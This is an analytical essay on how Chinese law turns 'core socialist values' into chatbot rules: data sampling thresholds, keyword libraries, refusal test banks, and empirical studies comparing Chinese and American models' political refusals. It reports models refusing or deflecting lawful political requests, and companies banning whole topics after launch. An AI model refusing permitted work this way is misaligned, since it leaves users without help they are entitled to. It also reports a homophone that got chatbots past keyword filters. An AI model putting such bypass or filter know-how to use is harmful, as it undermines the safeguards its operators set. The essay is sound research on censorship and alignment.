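In November 2012, the Chinese Communist Party's Eighteenth Congress adopted an official list of twelve "core socialist values". The party assigns four to the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four to society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four to the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). A little over ten years later, China began requiring chatbot companies to uphold these values.

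### From party congress to statute book

The list differs from what Lee Kuan Yew's interviews might lead a reader to expect. It includes democracy and freedom but omits the family, filial piety and the priority of the community over the individual. Harmony and patriotism have rough counterparts in Singapore's Shared Values, but the two lists otherwise have little in common.

The party decides what the words mean. It uses "democracy" to mean a system under its own leadership, which it now calls "whole-process people's democracy". In Document No. 9, an internal circular of April 2013 that later leaked, party leaders told officials to guard against "Western constitutional democracy" and "universal values".

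In March 2018 China's legislature amended the constitution, adding the party's leadership to Article 1 and the state's championing of the core socialist values to Article 24. Article 24 gives citizens and companies no specific duties, but two months later the party's Central Committee published a plan to work the values into the whole legal system within five to ten years. Legislators accordingly put them into the first article of the 2020 Civil Code, which covers matters such as contracts and inheritance. The plan is therefore enough to explain why the values also appear in a rule about AI.

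The official values were extended to AI-made media in 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis*, which cover deepfakes and similar material. Article 1 names promoting the values as one of the purposes of the rules. A stated purpose guides how officials interpret a rule, but it does not yet require companies to uphold the values.

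### Sovereignty over the internet, then over AI

Chinese officials had meanwhile developed the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, the idea that a state has the same authority over the internet within its borders as over its territory. The government stated it in a white paper in 2010. Xi Jinping gave a fuller version at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, where he said that each country has the right to choose how to develop and regulate its internet, free from interference.

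China's legislature wrote "cyberspace sovereignty" into the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, along with a commitment to spread the core socialist values. The central government's 2023 measures on generative AI list this law first among their legal bases. Article 20 of the measures applies the sovereignty doctrine fairly directly. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies use "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

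Xi presented the argument to other countries in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for partners in the Belt and Road investment programme. Under the initiative, anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in its internal affairs or social system. It also states that all countries have equal rights to develop AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", a phrase close to the Bangkok Declaration's "all countries, large and small".

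Some of this is ordinary, since European regulators also expect foreign companies to obey European law. But the "social system" includes one-party rule, so a foreign chatbot that criticised it could count as interference. The initiative also contains a statement that AI should conform to humanity's common values, including democracy and freedom. This is nearly the opposite of an appeal to cultural particularity. When Chinese officials address foreigners about AI, they claim the right to govern it as they choose, but they don't claim that their people's values are different.

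### The draft of April 2023 and the final text

The regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It approved a revised version on 23 May and issued it in July with six other bodies, including the ministries of education, science and public security, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The draft is available in a translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and the main changes were these:

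| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use, as well as public services | Services to the mainland public |
| Values | Generated content "shall reflect" them | Those who provide and use services must uphold them |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
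| Users | Must give their real identity | Must have a service agreement with the provider |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct the model, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | None of its own; penalties under other laws remain |

The Kobe University legal scholar Kawashima (2025) describes this in *The Balance between "Regulation and Innovation" in China's Generative AI Rules* as a sudden turn from a text that emphasised control to one that gives more weight to innovation. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"* also presented the changes as a concession to the AI industry, but one that kept the political limits on public services.

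The verb in the values clause also changed. The draft required content to *tixian* (embody or reflect) the values, an odd requirement for something like a recipe. The Chinese text of the final measures uses *jianchi* (uphold or adhere to) and places the duty on the people providing and using the service. A company can more plausibly meet this duty by taking precautions, even if some answers go wrong.

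In some respects, the softening is smaller than it looks. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that the deep synthesis rules still require providers to verify users' identities. The final measures also forbid content "harming the nation's image", which was not in the April list.

The exemption covers any company, university or other body that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory in Shenzhen could train a model that argues for Taiwanese independence without breaching the measures, though it might well break other rules. Officials probably wanted to leave room for research and exports. Exempting every model that only foreigners will use makes more sense if the purpose of the measures is to control what people in China can read than if it is to make Chinese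 AI express Chinese culture.

### What comes after the word "values"

Article 4(1) includes an instruction to uphold the twelve values but does not list or define them. It then bans generating content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. Its examples begin with inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image, inciting separatism, and undermining national unity and social stability. Terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information follow.

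The bans on the earlier items protect the state, and most governments restrict some of the later ones. None of the examples has much to do with friendliness, integrity or dedication to one's work, although the clause is supposed to be about such values.

The prohibitions also predate the party's adoption of the core socialist values by twelve years. In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued measures on internet services that ban nine kinds of content, including subversion of state power, damage to national unity, harm to the state's honour and interests, ethnic hatred, rumours and obscenity. Because these measures are an administrative regulation, Article 4(1) incorporates their prohibitions by reference. Officials put the values in front of this existing censorship list. One of the nine categories includes "feudal superstition", the party's name for much of Chinese folk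 religion, so the list does not consistently protect tradition.

Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, found that the April draft's version of the clause departed little from existing internet censorship, and expected the regulator to interpret the values according to political priorities. Vague words are common in law, and courts in many countries have defined phrases like "good faith" case by case. But the regulator that interprets the core socialist values for AI companies also decides whether they may launch their products, so the companies have little reason to argue for a generous reading.

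### Registration before launch

Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April draft required them to do this before offering the service to the public. The final article omits the word "before", but in practice what the measures call a filing works as a licence. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports that services must still register before public launch and that, to get approval, a company must show that its model passes a set of test questions based on a national technical standard.

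By CEIAS's count, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. The apps are generally built on models that had already registered. In 2023 Zhang reported that many Chinese lawyers doubted whether the regulator could enforce the draft rules effectively. The number of registrations suggests that companies found the final rules workable, but it does not measure how faithfully their models uphold the required values.

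Article 17 applies to services based on their political effect, specifically their capacity to mobilise people. It does not measure how many people a service offends. A chatbot that is disrespectful towards grandparents may offend more Chinese people than one that explains how to organise a petition.

### Companions, grandmothers and historical nihilism

The newest rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of conversation to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Five government departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). The rules do not cover customer service, work assistants, educational tools or ordinary question-answering unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The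 2023 measures still apply to companion services.

Many of the new duties protect users, and parents in most countries would probably welcome them. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text as *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services* (2026). Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop when a user asks to leave. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. They must not flatter users into a dependence that damages their real relationships.

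Article 8(1) forbids generating content contrary to the core socialist values, alongside inciting subversion and promoting "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The 2023 measures used the values to introduce a list of prohibitions, whereas Article 8(1) makes contradicting them one of the prohibitions. A regulator could therefore object to an answer that fits no other category. A companion chatbot that played an old woman and vividly recalled the famine of 1959 might breach the article both by contradicting the values and by promoting historical nihilism.

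Article 11(1) also requires training data to conform to the values. Where no other law sets the penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Officials had dropped the same 10,000 to 100,000 yuan range from the generative AI measures.

### The reasons officials and scholars give

Officials explained the 2023 measures in a published interview, *Answers to Reporters' Questions on the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services*. They gave three reasons: to carry out Xi's instructions and the decisions of the party leadership; to deal with false information, misuse of personal data, insecure data and discrimination; and to implement existing laws. None of these reasons is about Chinese culture, and the second would apply equally well in other countries. The stated aims of the 2026 rules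 are healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights.

Xin, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a case closer to the old argument about community. Her *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026) compares the draft of the companion rules with laws in New York and California. She argues that American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let the user decide what sort of relationship to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and surrounding relationships, and requires designers to build values into the product.

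This argument is serious, but it rests on human weakness, so it would apply to Americans too, as would Lee's case for order. It also supports only some of the rules. A legislator can require designers to discourage dependence without requiring them to uphold a party's list of values, and a user's loneliness does not explain why a companion chatbot must avoid historical nihilism.

Two other Chinese scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services*, criticise the companion rules for defining terms loosely, leaving unclear whom they regulate, and classifying vulnerable people too simply. They draw on foreign experience to suggest improvements, which they hope will give the world a "Chinese solution" with Chinese characteristics. Despite the phrase, they are recommending a standard to other countries, whereas the defenders of Asian values mostly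 asked other countries to leave them alone.

### Whether the AI rules descend from the Asian values debate

If the AI rules grew out of the 1990s argument, one might expect their drafters to invoke culture. They rarely did:

| Text | Culture or tradition | Party doctrine, security or sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions, 2022, Article 1 | None | Core socialist values, national security |
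| Generative AI measures, 2023, Articles 1 and 4 | Respect for "social mores", with no tradition named | Core socialist values, socialist system, national unity and image |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Respect for countries' differing policies and practices | Sovereignty and non-interference, beside humanity's common values |
| Draft companion rules, December 2025 | Training data must reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | Core socialist values, national security and honour |
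| Final companion rules, April 2026 | Spreading culture is an encouraged use | Core socialist values, national security, "historical nihilism" |

The draft companion rules of December 2025 are the exception. In Article 10(1), the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) asked for training data that conformed to the core socialist values and reflected traditional culture. The final version keeps the values but drops the reference to tradition. Officials may have thought nobody could check a data set for traditional culture, though harmony, one of the values they kept, is also hard to check for. In the same revision, they added a mention of the values to the list of forbidden content.

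The AI rules contain a claim of authority but no argument about culture. Laws seldom contain arguments, so this omission is weak evidence on its own, and Party leaders do make the cultural argument in speeches. In February 2014 Xi told the Politburo that the core socialist values had to rest on China's fine traditional culture. This is, in a sense, a claim that the list as a whole is distinctively Chinese.

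None of the texts in the table contains documented evidence of influence, such as a drafter citing Singapore's white paper or an official recalling what the delegates had agreed at Bangkok. Singapore could have influenced China, because Deng Xiaoping praised its social order in 1992 and said that China should learn from it, and many Chinese officials later trained there. But admiring Singapore's social order is different from copying its values, and China's twelve values do not closely resemble Singapore's five.

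The language of sovereignty has a better-documented source that predates the Asian values debate. CEIAS notes that non-interference in internal affairs comes from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which have been Chinese doctrine since 1954. Chinese diplomats could draw on that principle in Bangkok in 1993, and their successors could apply it to AI thirty years later, without the first use having caused the second.

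## How the duty is turned into data checks, filters and test questions

Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires chatbots to uphold the core socialist values but does not specify how anyone will check whether they do. The checks are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in 2026.

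A vendor of Chinese standards lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as "Recommended", so it is not formally binding. But officials can use it when they decide whether to register a chatbot, so a company that ignores it takes a large risk. CSET's translators were unsure how far its stricter parts could be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

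The standard replaces TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Nearly all the thresholds are unchanged, but the drafters moved most of the testing methods into an annex marked "for reference". They gave the same label to the list of risks, which was normative in the 2024 document.

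### Sampling the training data

Before a company collects training data from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open data set, it must check a random sample. It must reject the whole source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains any of 29 listed risks. After collecting the data, the company samples again and applies the same limit.

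Suppose a company samples 200 articles from a Taiwanese newspaper's website and finds that 11 of them, or 5.5 per cent, treat Taiwan as a country. If the company counts those articles as separatist, the share is high enough that it must give up the entire archive, including the recipes and baseball results. The rule removes a lot of harmless text written by Chinese speakers whom Beijing doesn't govern.

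The company must then filter all the data it has kept, using keywords, software and manual spot checks. To test the result, an assessor examines at least 4,000 items from each medium (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean.

Companies may use foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the drafters gave no ratio. They also dropped a 2024 rule that barred companies from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government wants Chinese models to benefit from websites it blocks and leaves the censoring to the companies, which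 is a likely reason for the change.

### Keywords and classifiers

Each company must keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks listed under the core socialist values, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

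Keyword matching cannot separate an official denunciation of separatism from a separatist leaflet, because both contain the same words. Companies therefore also build classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories. These must cover all 31 risks in the standard: the 29 already mentioned and two that apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the classifiers.

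Companies use the same tools on what users type. Under the 2024 document, they were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set their own limits and announce them. A new rule also requires models that run on a phone or other device to have a keyword filter and update it when they go online.

The weekly updates make it possible to censor news. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, beat people who were protesting about how officials had handled a case of teenage bullying. Researchers at the China Media Project entered "Jiangyou police" into several chatbots on the companies' own websites. Models from Zhipu and Moonshot refused to answer at once. DeepSeek's began an answer about the protests, which then disappeared from the screen. But when the researchers used "soy sauce", which sounds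 like the city's name in Chinese, two of the chatbots gave some information about the bullying.

The researchers could not see the companies' keyword lists, but the obvious explanation is that a filter reacted to a newly added phrase. No traditional value concerned the Jiangyou police in July. A defender of the filter could answer that the lasting value is social order and that the keyword only applies it. But someone still has to decide that order requires silence about a beating, and that decision is part of the claim of authority.

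### A thousand answers and a hundred failures

The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the eight values risks and nine kinds of discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The final text adds that it must cover every medium and language the service offers. The company also writes two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse.

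| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Answers to general test questions, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

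With the smallest samples an assessor can use, people read 1,000 of the service's answers. At least 90 per cent must be free of the listed risks, so up to 100 can contain one. The service may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it must refuse, and refuse at most 15 of the 300 it must not refuse. It has to pass every part, so a service that gave 1,000 faultless answers would still fail if it refused 16 questions it should have answered.

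The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that would fail without one. It has to train the model, and the drafters suggest doing so with the test questions and with examples that people have labelled for safety.

The 95 per cent refusal requirement applies only to the separate bank of questions that a model must refuse. A model could pass the general test without refusing anything, provided its answers were acceptable. Press reports sometimes merge these tests. 9to5Mac, for example, wrongly reported that the model faces 2,000 questions and must refuse 95 per cent of them.

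Officials also run their own tests, which seem to be harder. The Financial Times (2024) interviewed people who had been through the process before the final standard existed. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that a team from the regulator carried out the audit in the company's conference room (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). The process took months. The company failed the first time without learning clearly why, asked other companies what they had done, and passed on its second attempt.

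In practice, the regulator may expect more questions than the standard requires. According to Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the regulator wanted between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the standard's minimum. It also wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

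### Eight items under the heading of values

The annex of risks begins with a category headed as content that violates the core socialist values. It closely follows the list in Article 4 and has eight items:

| Item | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system | State power |
| Endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image | State power |
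| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | State power |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | General harm |
| Promoting ethnic hatred | General harm |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | General harm |
| Spreading false and harmful information | General harm |
| Other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit | Depends on the law |

Three items concern state power, four concern harms that most governments try to limit, and one is a catch-all, but none concerns what an outsider would call Chinese culture.

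Even on a generous count, culture is a minor element in a category that is supposed to be about values. The item on pornography may have some cultural content, because societies disagree about what is obscene. "Social stability" resembles the order that Lee Kuan Yew praised, and the catch-all item brings in the older ban on "feudal superstition".

The category refers to the twelve values only in its heading. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the listed risks, so a model can pass without expressing friendliness, dedication or patriotism. The 2024 document required companies to guide their models towards "positive" content, a small step beyond avoiding risks, but the drafters removed that requirement. The law imposes a duty to uphold the values, but the tests measure only whether a model avoids certain content.

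Companies are required to improve how well answers conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is the closest requirement to a test of what Chinese people think. A company could try to meet it by consulting surveys, but the drafters did not define mainstream perception or set a pass mark for it, and surveys taken under censorship may not reflect it accurately.

Officials and companies can also interpret the items broadly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample questions that one of the main bodies involved in drafting the standard helped to write, and that sellers marketed as a supplement. The sample treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. It also treats academic research and public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism,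 so that item, which I listed under general harms, belongs partly under state power.

The sample also classifies efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity. If companies train on questions like this, they apply a rule about "values" against one of China's own cultures. The sample is not part of the standard, and companies may use others, so it is evidence of how some insiders read the items, not of how every model works.

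The government's defenders can fairly point out that only three of the 31 risks concern state power. The rest include discrimination by sex or age, defamation, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy, and a European regulator could adopt most of that list. However, the drafters gave the values category more keywords per item than any other, and if the Wall Street Journal's figures are right, about half of the questions that companies train their models to decline are about politics. Under the standard's minimums, the three risks concerning state power would account for 60 of the 340 refusal questions that it assigns to particular risks, or 18 per cent.

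### Questions a model must answer

The drafters tried to prevent cautious companies from satisfying censors by making their chatbots refuse anything political. Under the main text, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite prohibited content, and must answer all others. The bank of questions it must not refuse has to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

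This part of the standard therefore treats culture and customs as subjects that a model must not refuse to discuss. It would help a user who wanted to learn about China, and it would count against a company whose model avoided the country's history altogether. It also suits a government that wants people to hear its own account of that history and praise for its political system, since a chatbot can't convey either if it refuses to discuss these subjects.

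Companies may still over-block, partly because they write the test questions themselves. Twenty questions about history could all be about the Tang dynasty, and a model could answer every one while refusing to discuss 1989.

The pass mark for refusals adds to the pressure. A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse will fail a 300-question sample by chance more than four times in ten. To pass reliably, it needs to refuse about 97 or 98 per cent. Training a model to refuse questions about separatism at that rate may also make it refuse innocent questions about Tibet. The limit on unnecessary refusals counters this, but only for the kinds of question the company has put in its bank.

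The drafters also left "refusal" undefined, so a company might count a deflection, a response that withholds the requested help without openly refusing, as an answer. For example, a user might ask about a banned protest and get a paragraph on the importance of reliable information, which tells them nothing about the protest.

Finally, companies have more reason to refuse questions after launch. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to respond during testing, but "once they go live, no one is watching", and that some companies had banned all topics related to Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. Companies must employ staff to monitor their services, so he presumably meant that nobody punishes a live chatbot for saying too little, rather than that nobody watches for forbidden answers. If a company expects trouble over a bad answer about Xi but not over refusals, it will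 refuse questions about him.

### Whether alignment research helps censors

Apart from the keyword lists, most of these methods are familiar to researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They filter training data to remove dangerous material, train models on labelled examples to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and put classifiers around the finished product. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argue that the alignment community is therefore building a censor's toolkit without intending to. Their argument is roughly this:

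1. Alignment methods make a model follow whatever values its controller chooses.
2. Some governments and companies choose values that serve their own power.
3. So better alignment methods also give these controllers better means of censorship and manipulation.

The methods differ in how deeply they change a model and how difficult they are to apply. Filtering the training data changes what a model knows, but it is expensive and few organisations can do it. Later training is cheaper and its effects last, though users can sometimes get round them. Filters and hidden instructions on a running model are the easiest to add and the most superficial. The Chinese standard uses all of these methods, so a user who gets past the keyword filter may find that the model never learned the fact she wanted.

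Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that any alignment suppresses something and that societies set different limits on free speech. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A government that appeals to cultural particularity might reject the human rights test as foreign. That would be awkward for China's government, which joined the other governments at Bangkok in reaffirming the principles of the Universal Declaration.

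The best reply is that censors do not need alignment research, and the Chinese government could have kept Tiananmen out of chatbots even if none had been published. Ball and Hackemann consider a version of this reply themselves, pointing out that a government can simply ban a model, and Western chatbots are already unavailable in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI tools to scan posts and remove sensitive ones, which requires no control over how a chatbot was trained. Keyword filters also work separately from the model. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, a sensitive word in a question or answer could force the user to start the conversation again.

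This reply is right about whether censorship is possible, but it leaves out that alignment methods let a censor offer a chatbot people want to use. With bans and keywords alone, a government has to choose between a useful chatbot and a safe one. A filter that blocks every mention of Tibet will also block questions about geography, and one that allows the word will miss a polite question about independence. To refuse 95 per cent of one bank and answer 95 per cent of the other, a model has to tell apart questions that use the same words, and later training is good at teaching this.

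This does not mean that researchers should stop. The same kind of training teaches a model to answer questions about Tibet's rivers but not its independence, and to help with chemistry homework but not with making a nerve agent. Nobody knows how to publish a method that works only for the chemistry. Ball and Hackemann do not call for a halt either, but they want developers to disclose how they align their models, and users to have competing models to choose from. Disclosure rules won't help much where the state itself orders the censorship, so Ball and Hackemann also propose benchmarks that outsiders can run on a model without its developer's cooperation.

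## What models under these rules say and decline to say

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it without the developer's help by asking it many questions and tallying its answers. Several teams have done this with Chinese models. They could not see the companies' filters or training data, but they could choose questions for which a cultural habit and a political restriction would produce different patterns of answers.

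### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published one of these tests in February 2026 as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They took 145 questions from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations each.

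When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Error rates differed less clearly between the two groups. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key parts of the correct answer, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 per cent, within the American range of 6 to 10. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

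The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions that they judged less sensitive, after checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them. These covered subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. Chinese companies train their models on different text, for users who may want different things, and often with less computing power, but any general weakness this caused should also appear on these 30 questions. A cultural reluctance to discuss politics or people in authority would not explain the smaller gap either.

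The rival explanation hardest to rule out is that a model may not know about sensitive subjects, because censors have removed them from much of the Chinese web. Pan and Xu counted phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not know" as refusals, so their figures don't always distinguish learned refusal from ignorance. To check, they asked the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is some evidence against the explanation, though a model that never read about an event won't know about it in English either.

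ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect. Regulation could explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins, and the researchers say their study does not establish a cause. Seven of their nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages describe products that companies have since replaced. The contrast between sensitive and less sensitive questions is more likely to have lasted than any particular figure.

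### The same request in Xi'an and Toulouse

Comparing different companies' models always leaves doubt about what caused a difference in their answers, because the models differ in many ways at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the name of the government. For example, a request about a pension reform named Chengdu and Xi'an in one version, Paris and Toulouse in another, and the fictional towns of Ashford and Northgate in a third.

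They also varied two other features. A request could support or oppose the government's policy. It could also ask for help with organising other people, through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting, or only with research or writing that one person would do alone. They call the second feature collective-action potential, the degree to which a request would help people organise together rather than just state an opinion. Across 18 topics, this made 216 political requests (18 × 3 × 2 × 2).

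The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of these are far more recent than the models in Pan and Xu's study. In English, they refused at these rates:

| Where the request was set | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
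| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Each percentage comes from 288 answers. The Chinese models treated the invented towns much like the French ones, so they were not reacting to place names in general. Kimi supplied a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it gave no plan and referred the user to official channels.

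The other two features also mattered. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings:

| Position | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests about 27 percentage points more often when they involved organising people, and 15 points more often when they opposed the government. The models were therefore more likely to refuse someone who wanted to gather people in support of the government than someone who wanted to criticise it on their own.

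### Why this looks more like protecting a regime

The Chinese models usually helped with a petition in Toulouse. A model that had learned a cultural dislike of public contention should have hesitated, just as a waiter who thinks it rude to complain in public will dislike complaints in any restaurant. If he minds only complaints about the restaurant that employs him, he is acting mostly out of loyalty or caution rather than manners.

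However, changing the country cannot settle the matter by itself. A consistent defender of cultural particularity could say that petitions suit the French but not the Chinese, and that a well-made Chinese model should respond differently for each country.

The results on collective action weaken that defence. Patriotism and harmony are on the official list of twelve values, and a peaceful rally in favour of a government policy seems to express both, so a model upholding the values should help with one. But even a friendly rally is a risk for a government that worries about crowds it did not assemble, because people who have learned to organise for a policy can later organise against one. Researchers who studied Chinese social media in the 2010s found a similar priority. Censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The 2023 measures also single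 out services with a "capacity for social mobilization".

A defender might still answer that Chinese people value order, and that crowds threaten order whichever side they take. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against a simple version of this answer. In their 12 requests about community activities with no political content, organising other people raised the Chinese models' refusals by only 8 points, so organising as such does not explain the refusals. The defender could narrow the claim to *political* crowds, and no experiment on chatbots can refute that. But the narrower claim needs evidence that ordinary Chinese people object to a lawful petition about pensions, and the surveys of attitudes to authority offer little.

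The models' restrictions are also broader than the pattern on social media would suggest, since they refused about 42 per cent of requests for help with solitary criticism of a government. The models could apparently distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three correctly labelled solitary political criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests about organising people in China. One plausible reason for the breadth of the restrictions is that companies fear the regulator and gain little by helping citizens write complaints, even if a government can learn something from them.

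### What the experiment leaves open

The American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, although no Chinese rule obliges them to. All the real foreign places in the experiment were in democracies, so the results cannot show whether the Chinese models refused because China is their developers' own country or because organising there may get a user arrested. A model trained to protect its users would hesitate over a strike in Shenzhen and help with one in Chicago, and this may explain some of the Chinese models' refusals too. Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap between China and foreign democracies was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. Repeating the experiment with cities in Russia or Vietnam would be a better test.

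Some of the requests also fit China badly. Six of the 18 topics were about elections, including a redistricting plan in Kunming and Jinan and voter-identification rules in Harbin and Shenyang. A model might decline these requests for that reason, but one would then expect it to correct the user. Topics such as the minimum wage and pensions don't have this problem.

A separate comparison in the same study, using requests that really were harmful, gave a much weaker result. The researchers matched 58 political requests, such as for help rigging an election or censoring the press, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as for help with hacking. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. To see how easily chance could produce this, they shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in all 70 possible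 ways. About 17 of the 70 gave a difference at least as large (*p* = 0.243, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

So this study does not show that Chinese models, as a group, are especially unwilling to help with political requests in general. That is compatible with Pan and Xu's findings, because all of their questions were about China. These models seem to differ from others mainly in how they treat Chinese politics, and a general score for "political refusals" would mostly miss that difference.

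No one showed that regulation caused these refusals, either. A company preparing for the official tests has an obvious reason to train its model to refuse in this way, but Liu and colleagues observed only the finished products. They counted an answer blocked by a company's separate filter as a refusal, so their figures cannot show whether the restriction is in the model or in a filter around it. The difference matters to users abroad because a downloaded copy of a model keeps the refusals it learned in training but doesn't include the filter on the company's website.

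### Deflection in Chinese

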